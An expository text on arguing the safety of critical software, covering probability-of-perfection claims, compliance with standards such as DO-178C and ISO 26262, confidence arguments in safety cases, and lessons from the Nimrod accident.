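
One line of research turns process evidence into a numerical claim about the product. Assessors estimate the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues write that this estimate can be used to assess whether a single system will run for its whole life without failing, and to assess a pair of diverse systems.

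For a single system, let *q* be the probability that the software is perfect and *p* its probability of failure on demand if it is not. The probability of handling *n* independent demands without a failure is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the demands accumulate, but the total never falls below *q*. If *q* is 0.9, the system has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing. Software that certainly has a fault and a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would have less than a 1 per cent chance of handling 50,000 demands without failing.

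A 10 per cent chance of imperfection would be far too high for a reactor's only protection system. Littlewood and Rushby combine a possibly perfect channel with an ordinary one, an idea prompted by the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. That system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a plausible claim of perfection. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

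Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Write *p*A for the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*B for the probability that B is imperfect. The pair fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B.

If *p*A is 0.001 and *p*B is 0.01, the pair's pfd is at most 0.00001. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand where A fails.

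Multiplying the two channels' pfds would be invalid, because a demand on which A fails is probably difficult, and B is therefore more likely to fail on it too. But B either has a fault or does not, whatever the demand, so once the values of *p*A and *p*B are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B is perfect.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

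- Either channel can make the plant safe on its own, with as little shared machinery as possible.
- The safety properties that define "perfect" are the right ones. A flawless channel built to protect against the wrong event would not help.
- The bound covers design faults. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity, and analyse unnecessary shutdowns separately.
- The assessors know *p*A and *p*B.

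In practice, assessors have only beliefs about the two probabilities, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineers misunderstood the plant, which would make both channels worse. If the engineers did misunderstand it, *p*A would be 0.0055 and *p*B 0.055. Otherwise *p*A would be 0.0005 and *p*B 0.005. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the 10⁻⁵ obtained by multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under what they consider plausible assumptions, assessors can allow for such dependence by estimating just three quantities.

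Process evidence is used to estimate *p*B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating channel B as a random choice from all the programs that might have been written for the task, with the development and assurance process determining how likely each one is. A *p*B of 0.01 means that one in a hundred programs produced this way would be imperfect. Supporting that figure from past projects alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 comparable programs that all turned out to be perfect, and nobody has such a record.

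German's figures show roughly how hard it is to justify 0.01. SPARK code averaged one anomaly per 250 lines. If 1 per cent of those anomalies affected safety, as was the case across all the analyses, there would be one safety-related anomaly per 25,000 lines. A channel of 1,000 lines would have about a 4 per cent chance of containing one. To justify 0.01, the developers would need a smaller program or further evidence, such as a proof.

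*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what assessors can conclude when successive tests may resemble one another. For software that may be perfect, more tests without a failure never reduce confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below a given limit. But a very long run of passes leaves two explanations, either that the software is perfect or that the tests were so alike that passing one meant passing them all. More of the same tests cannot distinguish between these, so assessors need other evidence, such as an account of how the testers chose their test cases.

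## Compliance arguments: claims that a standard has been met

Regulators more often ask whether developers met a standard than how likely their software is to be perfect. According to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015), compliance with DO-178B was for about two decades the primary route to approval for software on commercial aircraft. Regulators recognised its successor, DO-178C, in 2013.

The top claim of a compliance argument refers to a standard or regulation. Luo and colleagues give the example of a pattern from the OPENCOSS project for arguing how well the development process of a single component complies with a given standard. An assessor could accept such a conclusion and still think the standard useless, so a conclusion about safety needs further support.

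### Turning clauses into claims

To build a compliance argument, an author turns each clause of the standard into a claim. The support is usually a work product, meaning a document or other result that the standard requires. System S complies with standard X if, for every clause *c* in X, at least one of these statements is true:

- S, or its development, meets *c*.
- *c* does not apply to S.
- The developers deviated from *c* in a way that X permits, and justified the deviation.

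The table shows how four requirements from the software part of IEC 61508, in paraphrase, might appear in an argument for the insulin pump.

| Requirement | Claim | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Source code is readable, understandable and testable | The pump's source code has these qualities | Report of a code review |
| Programmers follow a suitable coding standard | The pump's programmers followed a suitable standard for their language | The coding standard, and results from an automatic checker |
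| Developers verify that the tools in an integrated toolset are compatible | The requirement does not apply, because the team used no integrated toolset | List of tools |
| The design uses one of several named timing schemes, or the developers justify another | The pump's own scheme guarantees a response in time | Timing analysis, and the reasons for the choice |

The claim "The pump's software complies with IEC 61508" follows deductively from claims that each clause of the standard has been met. Unlike the argument from five hazards to a safe pump, this one needs no extra premise that the list is complete, because the standard sets the full list of clauses.

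The doubt is about the individual claims, many of which need interpretation. For example, a team could review every module for wrong calculations without considering whether another programmer could follow the code, and still cite the review as support for the claim in the table's first row.

*Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, shows how much of this conversion can follow fixed rules. The paper proposes that manufacturers prepare the argument for a whole family of products, such as adaptive cruise control systems, before building any of them. One clause of ISO 26262 lists six kinds of information that a product's definition must include, and each becomes a claim that the developers have described that information adequately. Another set of clauses requires developers to estimate severity, exposure and controllability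 before they determine the ASIL. In the argument, "ASIL is determined correctly" rests on three claims that the developers estimated these values correctly. Because the argument adds "correctly" to the process steps, a completed form is not enough evidence for these claims.

Another of their rules arranges claims in the reverse order of the work. Under ISO 26262, developers define the product, start planning for safety, analyse the hazards and then write a functional safety concept. Chowdhury and colleagues put the last step at the top, so "Functional safety concept is verified" is supported only by "Safety goals are verified", which is supported by the existence of a safety plan. They apply this rule to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements. But the order of the work is a poor guide to which claims support which. Developers may need verified safety goals before they can verify the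 concept, yet they could verify the goals before anyone had looked at the concept. An argument needs the lower claim to be sufficient for the upper one, and here it is only necessary.

Where they can, Chowdhury and colleagues also take criteria for judging the evidence from the standard, such as the characteristics a safety requirement should have. Only about 5 per cent of the 519 requirements they counted supply such criteria, although one clause can apply to many documents. They also found that some clauses raise the problem of completeness again. A claim that the developers have mitigated all hazards is useful only if they found all the hazards, so the template adds claims about how thorough the search was and how expert the searchers were.

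### Compliance of a process and of a product

ISO 26262 comes close to defining a safety case as a compliance argument. It describes one as "the compilation of all work products that are used as evidence" that a vehicle system satisfies its requirements, though it also names arguments as a principal element. Martin, Krammer and colleagues, in *Process- and Product-based Lines of Argument for Automotive Safety Cases*, quote this definition and sort the work products by what they can show:

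- A project plan helps to show that the development process is capable and mature.
- The report of a confirmation review helps to show that the process complies with ISO 26262.
- The safety goals help to show that the product is safe.

Martin and colleagues' process argument requires project plans and review reports to exist, whatever they contain. Their product argument depends on the content of documents such as the safety goals. ISO 26262 examines the two separately, with a functional safety audit of the process and a functional safety assessment of the product. Their example is a high-voltage battery for a hybrid car. Its developers could pass the audit with a full set of documents and then fail the assessment if those documents describe a poor design.

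Some standards apply to the product alone. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) describes two stability tests from ASTM F977-00, the American standard for baby walkers. One measures the force needed to tip a walker that has been stopped by an obstacle. The other measures the turning force needed to tip it when a child leans over the side. A laboratory can run both tests on a shop-bought walker without the manufacturer's records, so different laboratories should get similar results.

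A repeatable test can still miss the danger. Wassyng and colleagues point out that these two tests could not have shown whether a baby would fall down unprotected stairs. Dynamic tests have since been added.

### From compliance to safety

An argument from compliance to safety needs three premises:

- **Compliance:** the system meets standard X.
- **Adequacy:** systems of kind K that meet X are acceptably safe.
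- **Scope:** this system is of kind K.

If all three are true, the system is acceptably safe. The inference is deductive only if adequacy holds without exception, and no sensible committee would promise that for its standard. A realistic version is that nearly all such systems are acceptably safe. The conclusion is then only probable, and a reviewer should look for anything that might make this system an exception.

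Baby walkers show that a standard can be inadequate even when it applies to a product and the product meets it. Health Canada banned all baby walkers after deciding that they were probably ineffective and that even a product-focused standard might not make them safe. A walker on sale at the time could have fallen within the standard's scope and passed every test. Wassyng and colleagues credit the standard with helping the regulator see this, because if well-made walkers were still unsafe, the problem had to be the basic concept of a baby walker.

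An author can support the adequacy premise in two ways, by explaining why meeting the clauses should make a system safe or by pointing to the safety record of systems that met them. Researchers have considered both for DO-178C.

### The argument implicit in DO-178C

DO-178C contains objectives for developers to meet but very little explanation of why meeting them makes software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018), working at NASA on a project for the FAA, reconstructed the missing argument. An earlier attempt by the MITRE Corporation was in effect a compliance argument. It followed the chapters of DO-178B, and its top claim was that developers had taken the document's considerations into account. Holloway and Graydon wanted the reasoning that leads from compliance to safe software. They kept to the standard's own words wherever possible, avoided guessing at unstated reasons,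 and finished the reconstruction before judging it.

They began with level D, the least critical level that has any objectives. The top claim there is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two others:

- The high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to the software.
- The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

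Five claims support the claim about the code. Three are that the code complies with the high-level requirements, behaves robustly, and is compatible with the computer it will run on. The other two are that the partitions between software components hold and that the configuration data files are correct and complete.

All of this concerns the product. Holloway and Graydon put most of the objectives about how people work into a separate confidence argument, which covers planning, checks on the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance, and liaison with the certification authority. They found that, with few exceptions, the objectives divided cleanly between the two arguments. In their reconstruction, a good process is therefore a reason to believe that the software is correct. This does not require inferring a failure rate from the process, so the argument avoids the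 inductive gap that Habli and colleagues criticise.

#### Correct software and safe software

The main argument moves from claims about correctness to a claim about safety. Holloway and Graydon accept this step because DO-178C assumes that a separate team assesses the safety of the whole aircraft system. That team must ensure that the system requirements include everything needed for acceptable safety. Software developers must send the safety team any requirements they add. If the requirements are sufficient for safety and the software meets them, the software is acceptably safe.

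If the requirements overlook a hazard, developers who follow DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. The A320's landing logic at Warsaw, for example, did what its designers specified, but the aircraft ran off the runway. The safety team also assigns the software level. If it assigns level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, the developers are more likely to introduce a critical error and miss it.

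These dependencies belong in the scope premise. For DO-178C, "kind K" has to mean something like "airborne software whose requirements and level come from a competent system safety process". Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work poorly in industries where software developers write their own requirements. A small company that wrote both the requirements and the code for an insulin pump could meet every DO-178C objective without anyone having considered how the pump might harm a patient.

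New development techniques also make the scope premise harder to defend. DO-178B was a complete rewrite in 1992, and DO-178C only updated it, so much of the current guidance is more than thirty years old. The committee dealt with later techniques in supplements. For example, if developers simulate a model to show that their requirements are accurate and consistent, the model-based development supplement requires them to show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are also correct. Holloway and Graydon also question whether separate processes for safety assessment and software development will remain possible as more aircraft functions move into software.

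#### Missing reasons

DO-178C leaves much of the adequacy premise unexplained, even within its scope. The table lists what developers must demonstrate about high-level requirements and the lowest software level at which each item applies.

| Property of the high-level requirements | Required from |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the system requirements | Level D |
| Accuracy and consistency | Level D |
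| Traceability to the system requirements | Level D |
| Verifiability | Level C |
| Conformance to standards | Level C |
| Accuracy of algorithms | Level C |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Level B |

Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its supporting document for why three properties are enough at level D, or why compatibility with the computer matters for requirements at level B but not at level C. At such points, their reconstruction contains only a statement that showing the listed properties is sufficient.

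The rule against guessing made this result more likely, and unwritten reasons may still be good. But the committee that produced DO-178C tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Holloway and Graydon report that its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed. They agreed much less about why, and even less about which objectives belonged to which level.

Holloway and Graydon judge the main argument generally adequate in the abstract, given its assumptions about the safety process. They think no one can judge the supporting arguments without seeing the documents from an actual project, so they see some wisdom in the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. If they are right, an assessor cannot simply assume that DO-178C is adequate and check only that a new project complied with it.

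The compliance premise also has a weak point. The whole argument rests on the developers' documents, but DO-178C does not consistently require developers to show that these are unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. For example, developers must show that their high-level requirements are consistent, but no objective directly requires them to show that the requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon therefore had to assume that the documents have these characteristics. Assessors may differ on whether to insist that developers demonstrate them, and Holloway and Graydon suspect that this explains some of the variation in effort that companies anecdotally report when they seek approval.

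### The service record

Even without the missing reasons, a defender of DO-178C can point out that airliners have depended for decades on software approved under the DO-178 documents. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, agree that software in aviation has a good safety record. They add that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what it would mean for one to work.

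Because compliance was the primary route to approval, developers produced little airliner software in any other way during the same period, so there is little to compare the record with. The record of SIL 4 railway equipment had the same weakness. Aviation also has redundant systems, trained pilots, experienced manufacturers and the separate safety process on which DO-178C relies. Any of these could account for much of the good record, and because they nearly always occur together, it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

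It is also unclear which accidents should count. If an investigator leaves out accidents like Warsaw because the software met its requirements, the remaining record is evidence that DO-178C produces correct software, but it is little evidence that the aircraft are safe. If the investigator includes them, the record partly measures the quality of system requirements, which engineers write outside DO-178C.

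The record is therefore good evidence for the whole arrangement under which airliner software is developed and approved. It gives fair support to a claim about a new flight control program if an established manufacturer develops it in the usual way for a familiar kind of aircraft. It gives much less support to a claim about a medical device whose maker uses DO-178C without the rest of the arrangement.

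### Whether certifiers should examine the product

Wassyng and colleagues object to the entire approach. They find it strange that regulators test a baby walker against a standard written for baby walkers, yet certify a pacemaker under general standards for software processes. They think an assessor should decide whether to certify a product by measuring agreed attributes of it and judging the results by an agreed rule. They expect this to make certification more predictable and to reduce failures after licensing.

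Their criticism is persuasive where a standard gives assessors nothing to measure. They fault the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software for describing the kind of process likely to produce good software without specifying which attributes of the resulting documents an assessor will examine or how. They prefer the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security. Its seven assurance levels run from "functionally tested" to "formally verified design and tested", and a companion document sets out the evaluator's steps in advance. Even so, they think the Common Criteria prescribe the development process in too much detail.

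The comparison with baby walkers works less well for software testing. A walker that withstands a strong push will withstand a weaker one in the same place, so a few measurements can cover many situations. Software lacks this regularity, so a pump could calculate the right dose for blood sugar readings of 5.0 and 5.2 but the wrong one for 5.1. Testing the finished product also cannot show in any reasonable time that it meets the most demanding failure rates.

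The most detailed example from Wassyng and colleagues relies on proof as well as tests. In 1988, Canadian regulators were deciding whether to license the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, which had the country's first software-controlled shutdown system. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, they asked for formal proofs of correctness in addition to other checks. The utility delivered more than twenty large binders for the two shutdown systems, and the regulators examined each system in a guided walkthrough. They granted the licence but told the utility to redesign the software completely to make it easier to maintain.

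For the redesign, the utility and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited wrote the required behaviour as mathematical tables. Engineers who knew the plant could read the tables, and software tools could translate them for a theorem prover, which helped to check the design against the requirements. The utility also asked the regulator to comment in advance on the documents it would submit. Licensing went smoothly this time, and Wassyng and colleagues attribute much of this to the early agreement. It probably also helped that both sides had been through the process before for the same shutdown systems.

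Darlington is a good example of certification based on evidence about the product, since the regulator mainly evaluated the agreed documents on requirements, design and code. But the regulator also wanted to understand and comment on the development process, which the company designed to produce this evidence. Darlington differs from the guidance that Wassyng and colleagues criticise because both sides knew beforehand what evidence the regulator would judge.

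DO-178C falls between the two. Its main argument, as Holloway and Graydon reconstruct it, consists of claims about requirements and code, so it covers more than process. However, those claims are about meeting requirements, and none directly mentions a hazard. The evidence is also the developer's own documents, whereas a regulator of baby walkers would run the tests independently.

### Compliance inside a safety case

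A regulator can require both a safety case and compliance with standards. In Britain, nuclear operators must produce safety cases under licence conditions that set high-level goals but don't prescribe how to meet them. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* quotes the regulator's assessment principles, which nevertheless call for compliance with "appropriate standards and practices" where a system's reliability depends significantly on software. The compliance argument is then one part of a larger case, in which the operator must still argue that the system is safe.

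Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, considers such a combination sensible. Some developers believe compliance is enough, even though there is no consensus in the standards. Others write an assurance case and ignore the experience recorded in the standards.

In a combined case for the insulin pump, the author might cite compliance with a coding standard as a reason to expect few uninitialised variables, which can make a program behave unpredictably. This reason is specific enough for a reviewer to check against the coding rules and the code. The author would still need a product argument to show that the dose calculation is correct.

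The FAA has explored a more radical change. Holloway and Graydon reported in 2018 that the agency was drafting a small set of "overarching properties" as the basis for an optional alternative route to approval, and was using assurance cases to work out how assessors should evaluate those properties. Their reconstruction of DO-178C contributed to the first draft of the properties.

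## Confidence arguments: claims that another argument is good enough

In 2011 Hawkins and colleagues, including Graydon, proposed that a safety case should consist of two linked arguments: a safety argument about how the system controls its hazards, and a confidence argument about why anyone should believe the safety argument. Seven years later, Holloway and Graydon used this division to separate DO-178C's claims about software from its claims about how people work.

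The strict rule for product arguments excludes claims about tests, tools and people from the safety argument. Those claims still matter, so they go into the confidence argument, where everything must relate to a particular step of the safety argument. An author who mentions that the company uses a respected testing tool, for example, must say which piece of evidence the tool produced.

Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their preliminary experience, the division made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they give no measurements. Moving material out of the core argument necessarily shrinks it, and the two arguments together could well be longer than the original.

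### What an author asserts by drawing an arrow

Each arrow in a GSN diagram represents an assertion that is not written in any of the boxes. An arrow from a goal to the goals beneath it means that the lower claims, if true, are enough to support the upper one. An arrow to a context element means that the information is right for this part of the argument, and an arrow to a solution means that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. Hawkins and colleagues call these asserted inference, asserted context and asserted solution. The diagram's author marks each arrow with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, and writes a confidence argument for the assertion.

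A confidence argument for a context or solution has to show that the item is both trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate. For example, a flawless fault tree for last year's pump is inappropriate if the design has changed, while a fault tree for the current pump is untrustworthy if it leaves out a valve failure. Hawkins and colleagues want authors to argue the two points separately because trustworthiness is generally easier to show, and an author might otherwise argue only that point.

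### When a gap in knowledge is acceptable

Hawkins and colleagues provide an argument pattern for the claim that an inference deserves sufficient confidence. It has three supporting claims:

1. Credible support exists for the inference.
2. The author has identified its assurance deficits, the gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

For a context element or a solution, the author uses the same three claims twice, once for trustworthiness and once for appropriateness. Support for the first claim usually comes from facts about test plans, tools and version control, so many confidence arguments consist largely of process claims.

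The third claim requires the most judgement. For each deficit, the author considers how likely counter-evidence is to exist and how sensitive the rest of the safety argument is to the gap. Suppose a program must always return a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The author should ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one, and how much a loop would weaken the argument. If the system has a watchdog timer, the effect may be small.

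In the pattern's diagram, an author needs to establish only one of these, low likelihood or low sensitivity. Low sensitivity is usually the safer basis because it depends on other parts of the case that a reviewer can inspect, whereas a claim that counter-evidence is unlikely is a prediction about what people would find if they looked.

An author can nearly always collect more evidence but can never remove every deficit. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend matching the effort spent on a deficit to the risk it poses. Experts judge that risk from how likely the assertion is to be false and how badly that would harm the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues keep these judgements qualitative and leave numerical measures of confidence to other researchers.

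### The pump's design document

The claim that the insulin pump is adequately safe refers to the pump's design documentation as context. If the documentation does not match the pump, the safety argument may describe a different device from the one in use. Hawkins and colleagues develop part of the confidence argument for this reference to the documentation and consider three deficits. They leave one, the possibility that the safety argument cites the wrong version of the documentation, without further support. The table shows how they treat the other two.

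| Deficit | Why counter-evidence is unlikely | Why the safety argument is not very sensitive to it |
|---|---|---|
| The commercial word processor may have corrupted the document | Nobody has reported such deficiencies in the program from the field | Tests and analysis of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document |
| A patient may have altered the pump, so that the document no longer describes it | Patients are generally considered responsible, and there are no reports of tampering | The pump's own checks would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm |

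The word processor affects whether the document is trustworthy, and tampering affects whether it is appropriate for the pump in use.

Both entries in the middle column rely on a lack of reports, which is weak evidence unless somebody has looked for the problem. A patient who had altered a pump would have little reason to tell the manufacturer.

The claims about sensitivity are stronger but also have limits. Suppose the word processor changed a maximum dose of 10 units to 100. If this happened after the programmers had finished, tests of the pump would expose the difference. If the programmers and testers both worked from the corrupted document, the pump would permit 100 units and pass its tests. The claim therefore depends on a further fact, such as the testers having taken their expected results from the original safety requirements. Similarly, the pump's checks help only if they still work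 after a patient alters the pump.

The inference from the five hazards to a safe pump also has an assurance claim point. Hawkins and colleagues consider this part of the confidence argument simple to write because arguing safety hazard by hazard is a widely accepted strategy. That acceptance supports the method in general, but whether it works for this pump depends mostly on whether the hazard list is complete, which they treat at a separate assurance claim point.

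### Reducing deficits

If a deficit is too serious to accept, Hawkins and colleagues suggest four ways to reduce it. Applied to the pump, they might look like this:

- **Change the design.** If nobody can show with enough confidence that the software limits the dose, engineers could add a mechanical limiter.
- **Change how people use the system.** The manufacturer could restrict the pump to patients under medical supervision.
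- **Change the safety argument.** The author could add an independent source of evidence, such as a mathematical analysis of the dose calculation.
- **Add evidence to the confidence argument.** The testers could cover more of the program.

The first two affect patients as well as readers. Admitting a gap in the evidence may therefore lead to a safer pump, if the engineers can still change it.

Several lines of argument may also share a deficit. Suppose the author supports the dose calculation with both tests and a mathematical analysis, and accepts gaps in each because the other covers them. If both rely on the same faulty requirement, both will be wrong, much as two diverse interlock handlers on a missile can fail together. A reviewer who examined the two assurance claim points separately could accept both. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want an overall confidence argument that covers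 the whole safety argument and examines where its lines of support share a weakness.

They accept that justifying every arrow in a large safety case may be impractical, and would prioritize the steps that contribute most to reducing risk. In a later account of the method, Hawkins recommends confidence arguments only for specific elements where confidence must be demonstrated.

### Fallacies in three safety cases

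Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) that faulty reasoning was common in published safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments, from fields including air traffic management, rail and nuclear engineering, and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two team members independently read each argument and noted any reasoning that seemed faulty, then agreed on which notes described real fallacies.

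One safety case was for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. Another was about whether radioactive waste could be stored for ten million years in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all European air traffic management. The table leaves out one note about the waste store that the reviewers later withdrew. The column for fallacies found by both reviewers is calculated from the other figures.

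| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The most common fallacy in the vertical separation case was to support a claim with irrelevant reasons. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Of the four supporting claims, only one was about validity. The other three were that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which would be equally true of a bad course. An author who had to justify this inference at an assurance claim point would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

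The whole airspace case argued that the airspace would be safe because each geographic area was safe. It did not cover what happens when a controller in one area hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from its parts while ignoring how the parts interact.

The waste store's case was the most convincing of the three. It included a claim that uncertainties had been treated pessimistically, but no evidence for this. It also relied on a panel of experts to choose which scenarios to study, with no explanation of which suggestions the panel had rejected and why.

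The total of 45 exaggerates the variety of mistakes. In the vertical separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were instances of the same inference. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances, which accounts for much of the difference between the reviewers. They also disagreed about misleading uses of language in that case: each found two, but they had none in common. A third reviewer would probably have found more fallacies, and might have rejected some of these.

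Greenwell and colleagues chose three safety cases because they were easy to review, and two were preliminary, so their study cannot show how common fallacies are in general. It is better evidence that experienced authors make basic reasoning mistakes and that one careful reader will not find them all. The study did not assess whether the systems were safe.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, adapted from five general lists. One is arguing from ignorance, which means supporting a claim by pointing out that nobody has evidence against it. This is legitimate if the author cites a thorough enough search for such evidence. The claim that nobody has reported tampering with insulin pumps would need such a search. They left out wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to justify a claim in a safety case by saying that somebody wants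 it to be true.

### The Nimrod safety case

Wishful thinking can undermine a safety case without appearing in its text. On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave severely criticised in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of his official inquiry.

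According to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years. Haddon-Cave found that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A team that starts with that belief will see missing evidence as a gap in the paperwork rather than a possible danger.

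*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the failings of the Nimrod safety case. Its writers had not properly closed or mitigated 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write the case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials accepted it during a slide presentation.

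Haddon-Cave also found problems in military safety cases generally. Authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check the process behind a case rather than its substance. He warned that GSN diagrams can be so large and complex that they give false comfort, and that an author who sets out to prove a system safe may fit the reasoning to that conclusion.

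Hawkins and colleagues cite the inquiry in support of their proposal because many of these problems come from safety cases that bury the main risks in other material. A short safety argument would have made it harder to overlook fuel next to a hot pipe. But the open risks were gaps in the safety argument itself, and a reader could see without a confidence argument that 40 per cent of the risks remained open. A team convinced that the aircraft was safe might also have cited its 30 years of flying as a reason for confidence. Independent advice was not enough either, since the company QinetiQ was independent adviser on the case, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

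People have drawn opposite conclusions about safety cases from the accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the military keep them, write them in-house with help from operators and maintainers, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

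### Confirmation bias

The assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway illustrates what Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, regards as a general weakness of the approach. She is the best-known critic of safety cases and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). A GSN diagram begins with the conclusion that a system is safe. As Hawkins summarises Leveson's objection, an author who begins there will look for evidence that supports the conclusion and tend to ignore evidence that does not.

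The bias could also affect regulators. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Rae paraphrases Leveson as suggesting that regulators come to share the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias, since they too receive their evidence from developers who want approval. Ladkin assumes that these assessors are largely unbiased, which their colleagues may find hard to judge.

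A later post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, draws on direct experience of companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. The writer sees no systematic bias in how assessors approach the two, but thinks that regulations can create biases, and gives the example of weak rules in IEC 61508 for accepting old software as "proven in use". Another post under that title (2014) accepts that regulators who rely on safety cases may be more likely to accept an unsafe system, but objects to calling the cause "confirmation bias".

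Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, reject some of the criticism because it is based on the mistaken assumption that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, concludes from earlier research that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

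Hawkins proposes limiting any such bias by challenging the argument while writing it. After adding each level of claims, the author looks for reasons why they might be wrong. Before continuing to the next level, the author decides whether to change the argument, add a confidence argument or add claims about operation. Independent reviewers examine the case later, possibly several times.

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a record of the pump delivering an overdose. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the support justifies the claim. For example, if the testers used an old version of the software, the pump may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is.

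The method requires authors to look for contrary evidence, and early challenges can still influence the design. But it depends on the same people who wrote the claims, and Hawkins illustrates it with a simplified infusion pump rather than testing it in a trial. Nobody in this debate offers a controlled comparison of how often assessors accept unsafe systems with and without safety cases.

### Confidence in the confidence argument

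A confidence argument has inferences, context and evidence, and any of these could be wrong. If a step in the safety argument needs a confidence argument, a step in the confidence argument seems to need one too. The top of the pump argument has five assurance claim points. If each confidence argument also had five steps to justify, the next layer would need 25 more arguments and the one after that 125.

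Hawkins and colleagues give rules for stopping that would end the regress, although they do not discuss it directly. Under these rules, an author should keep breaking down the support for an assertion until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence counts in its favour. This test is easy to meet, because an observer can agree that a test report counts in favour of a claim and still think it far too little. Deciding whether the remaining deficits are acceptable is more demanding, and the author stops when more work would be out of proportion to the risk.

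These rules rely on judgement to stop the regress. Any argument has to end in something that people accept without further argument, as an ordinary safety argument does with its evidence. The layers also matter less as they get further from the system. For example, a mistake in the reasons for trusting a word processor will rarely affect whether a patient receives too much insulin. The objection is therefore a weak reason to abandon confidence arguments, but it does show that they cannot settle every doubt. It also gives some support for putting the reasons for confidence in the main argument, as some researchers prefer.

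### Justifications without a separate argument

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) take this view in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. They work for DNV, a company that assures ships and industrial systems, and find that safety cases easily become cluttered. They ask safety case writers to justify every strategy by explaining why it is valid in the circumstances. If a reader has good reason to trust these justifications and the supporting claims, they argue, the reader has good reason to trust the conclusion, and no special confidence argument is necessary.

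Dividing the safety case into modules that follow the system's design keeps the justifications manageable. Each component has a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. An insulin pump's controller might guarantee never to deliver more than 10 units, assuming that the flow sensor is accurate to within 5 per cent. The sensor might guarantee an accuracy of 3 per cent. One module would contain the argument that the controller meets its guarantee, another that the sensor does, and a third that the sensor's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption.

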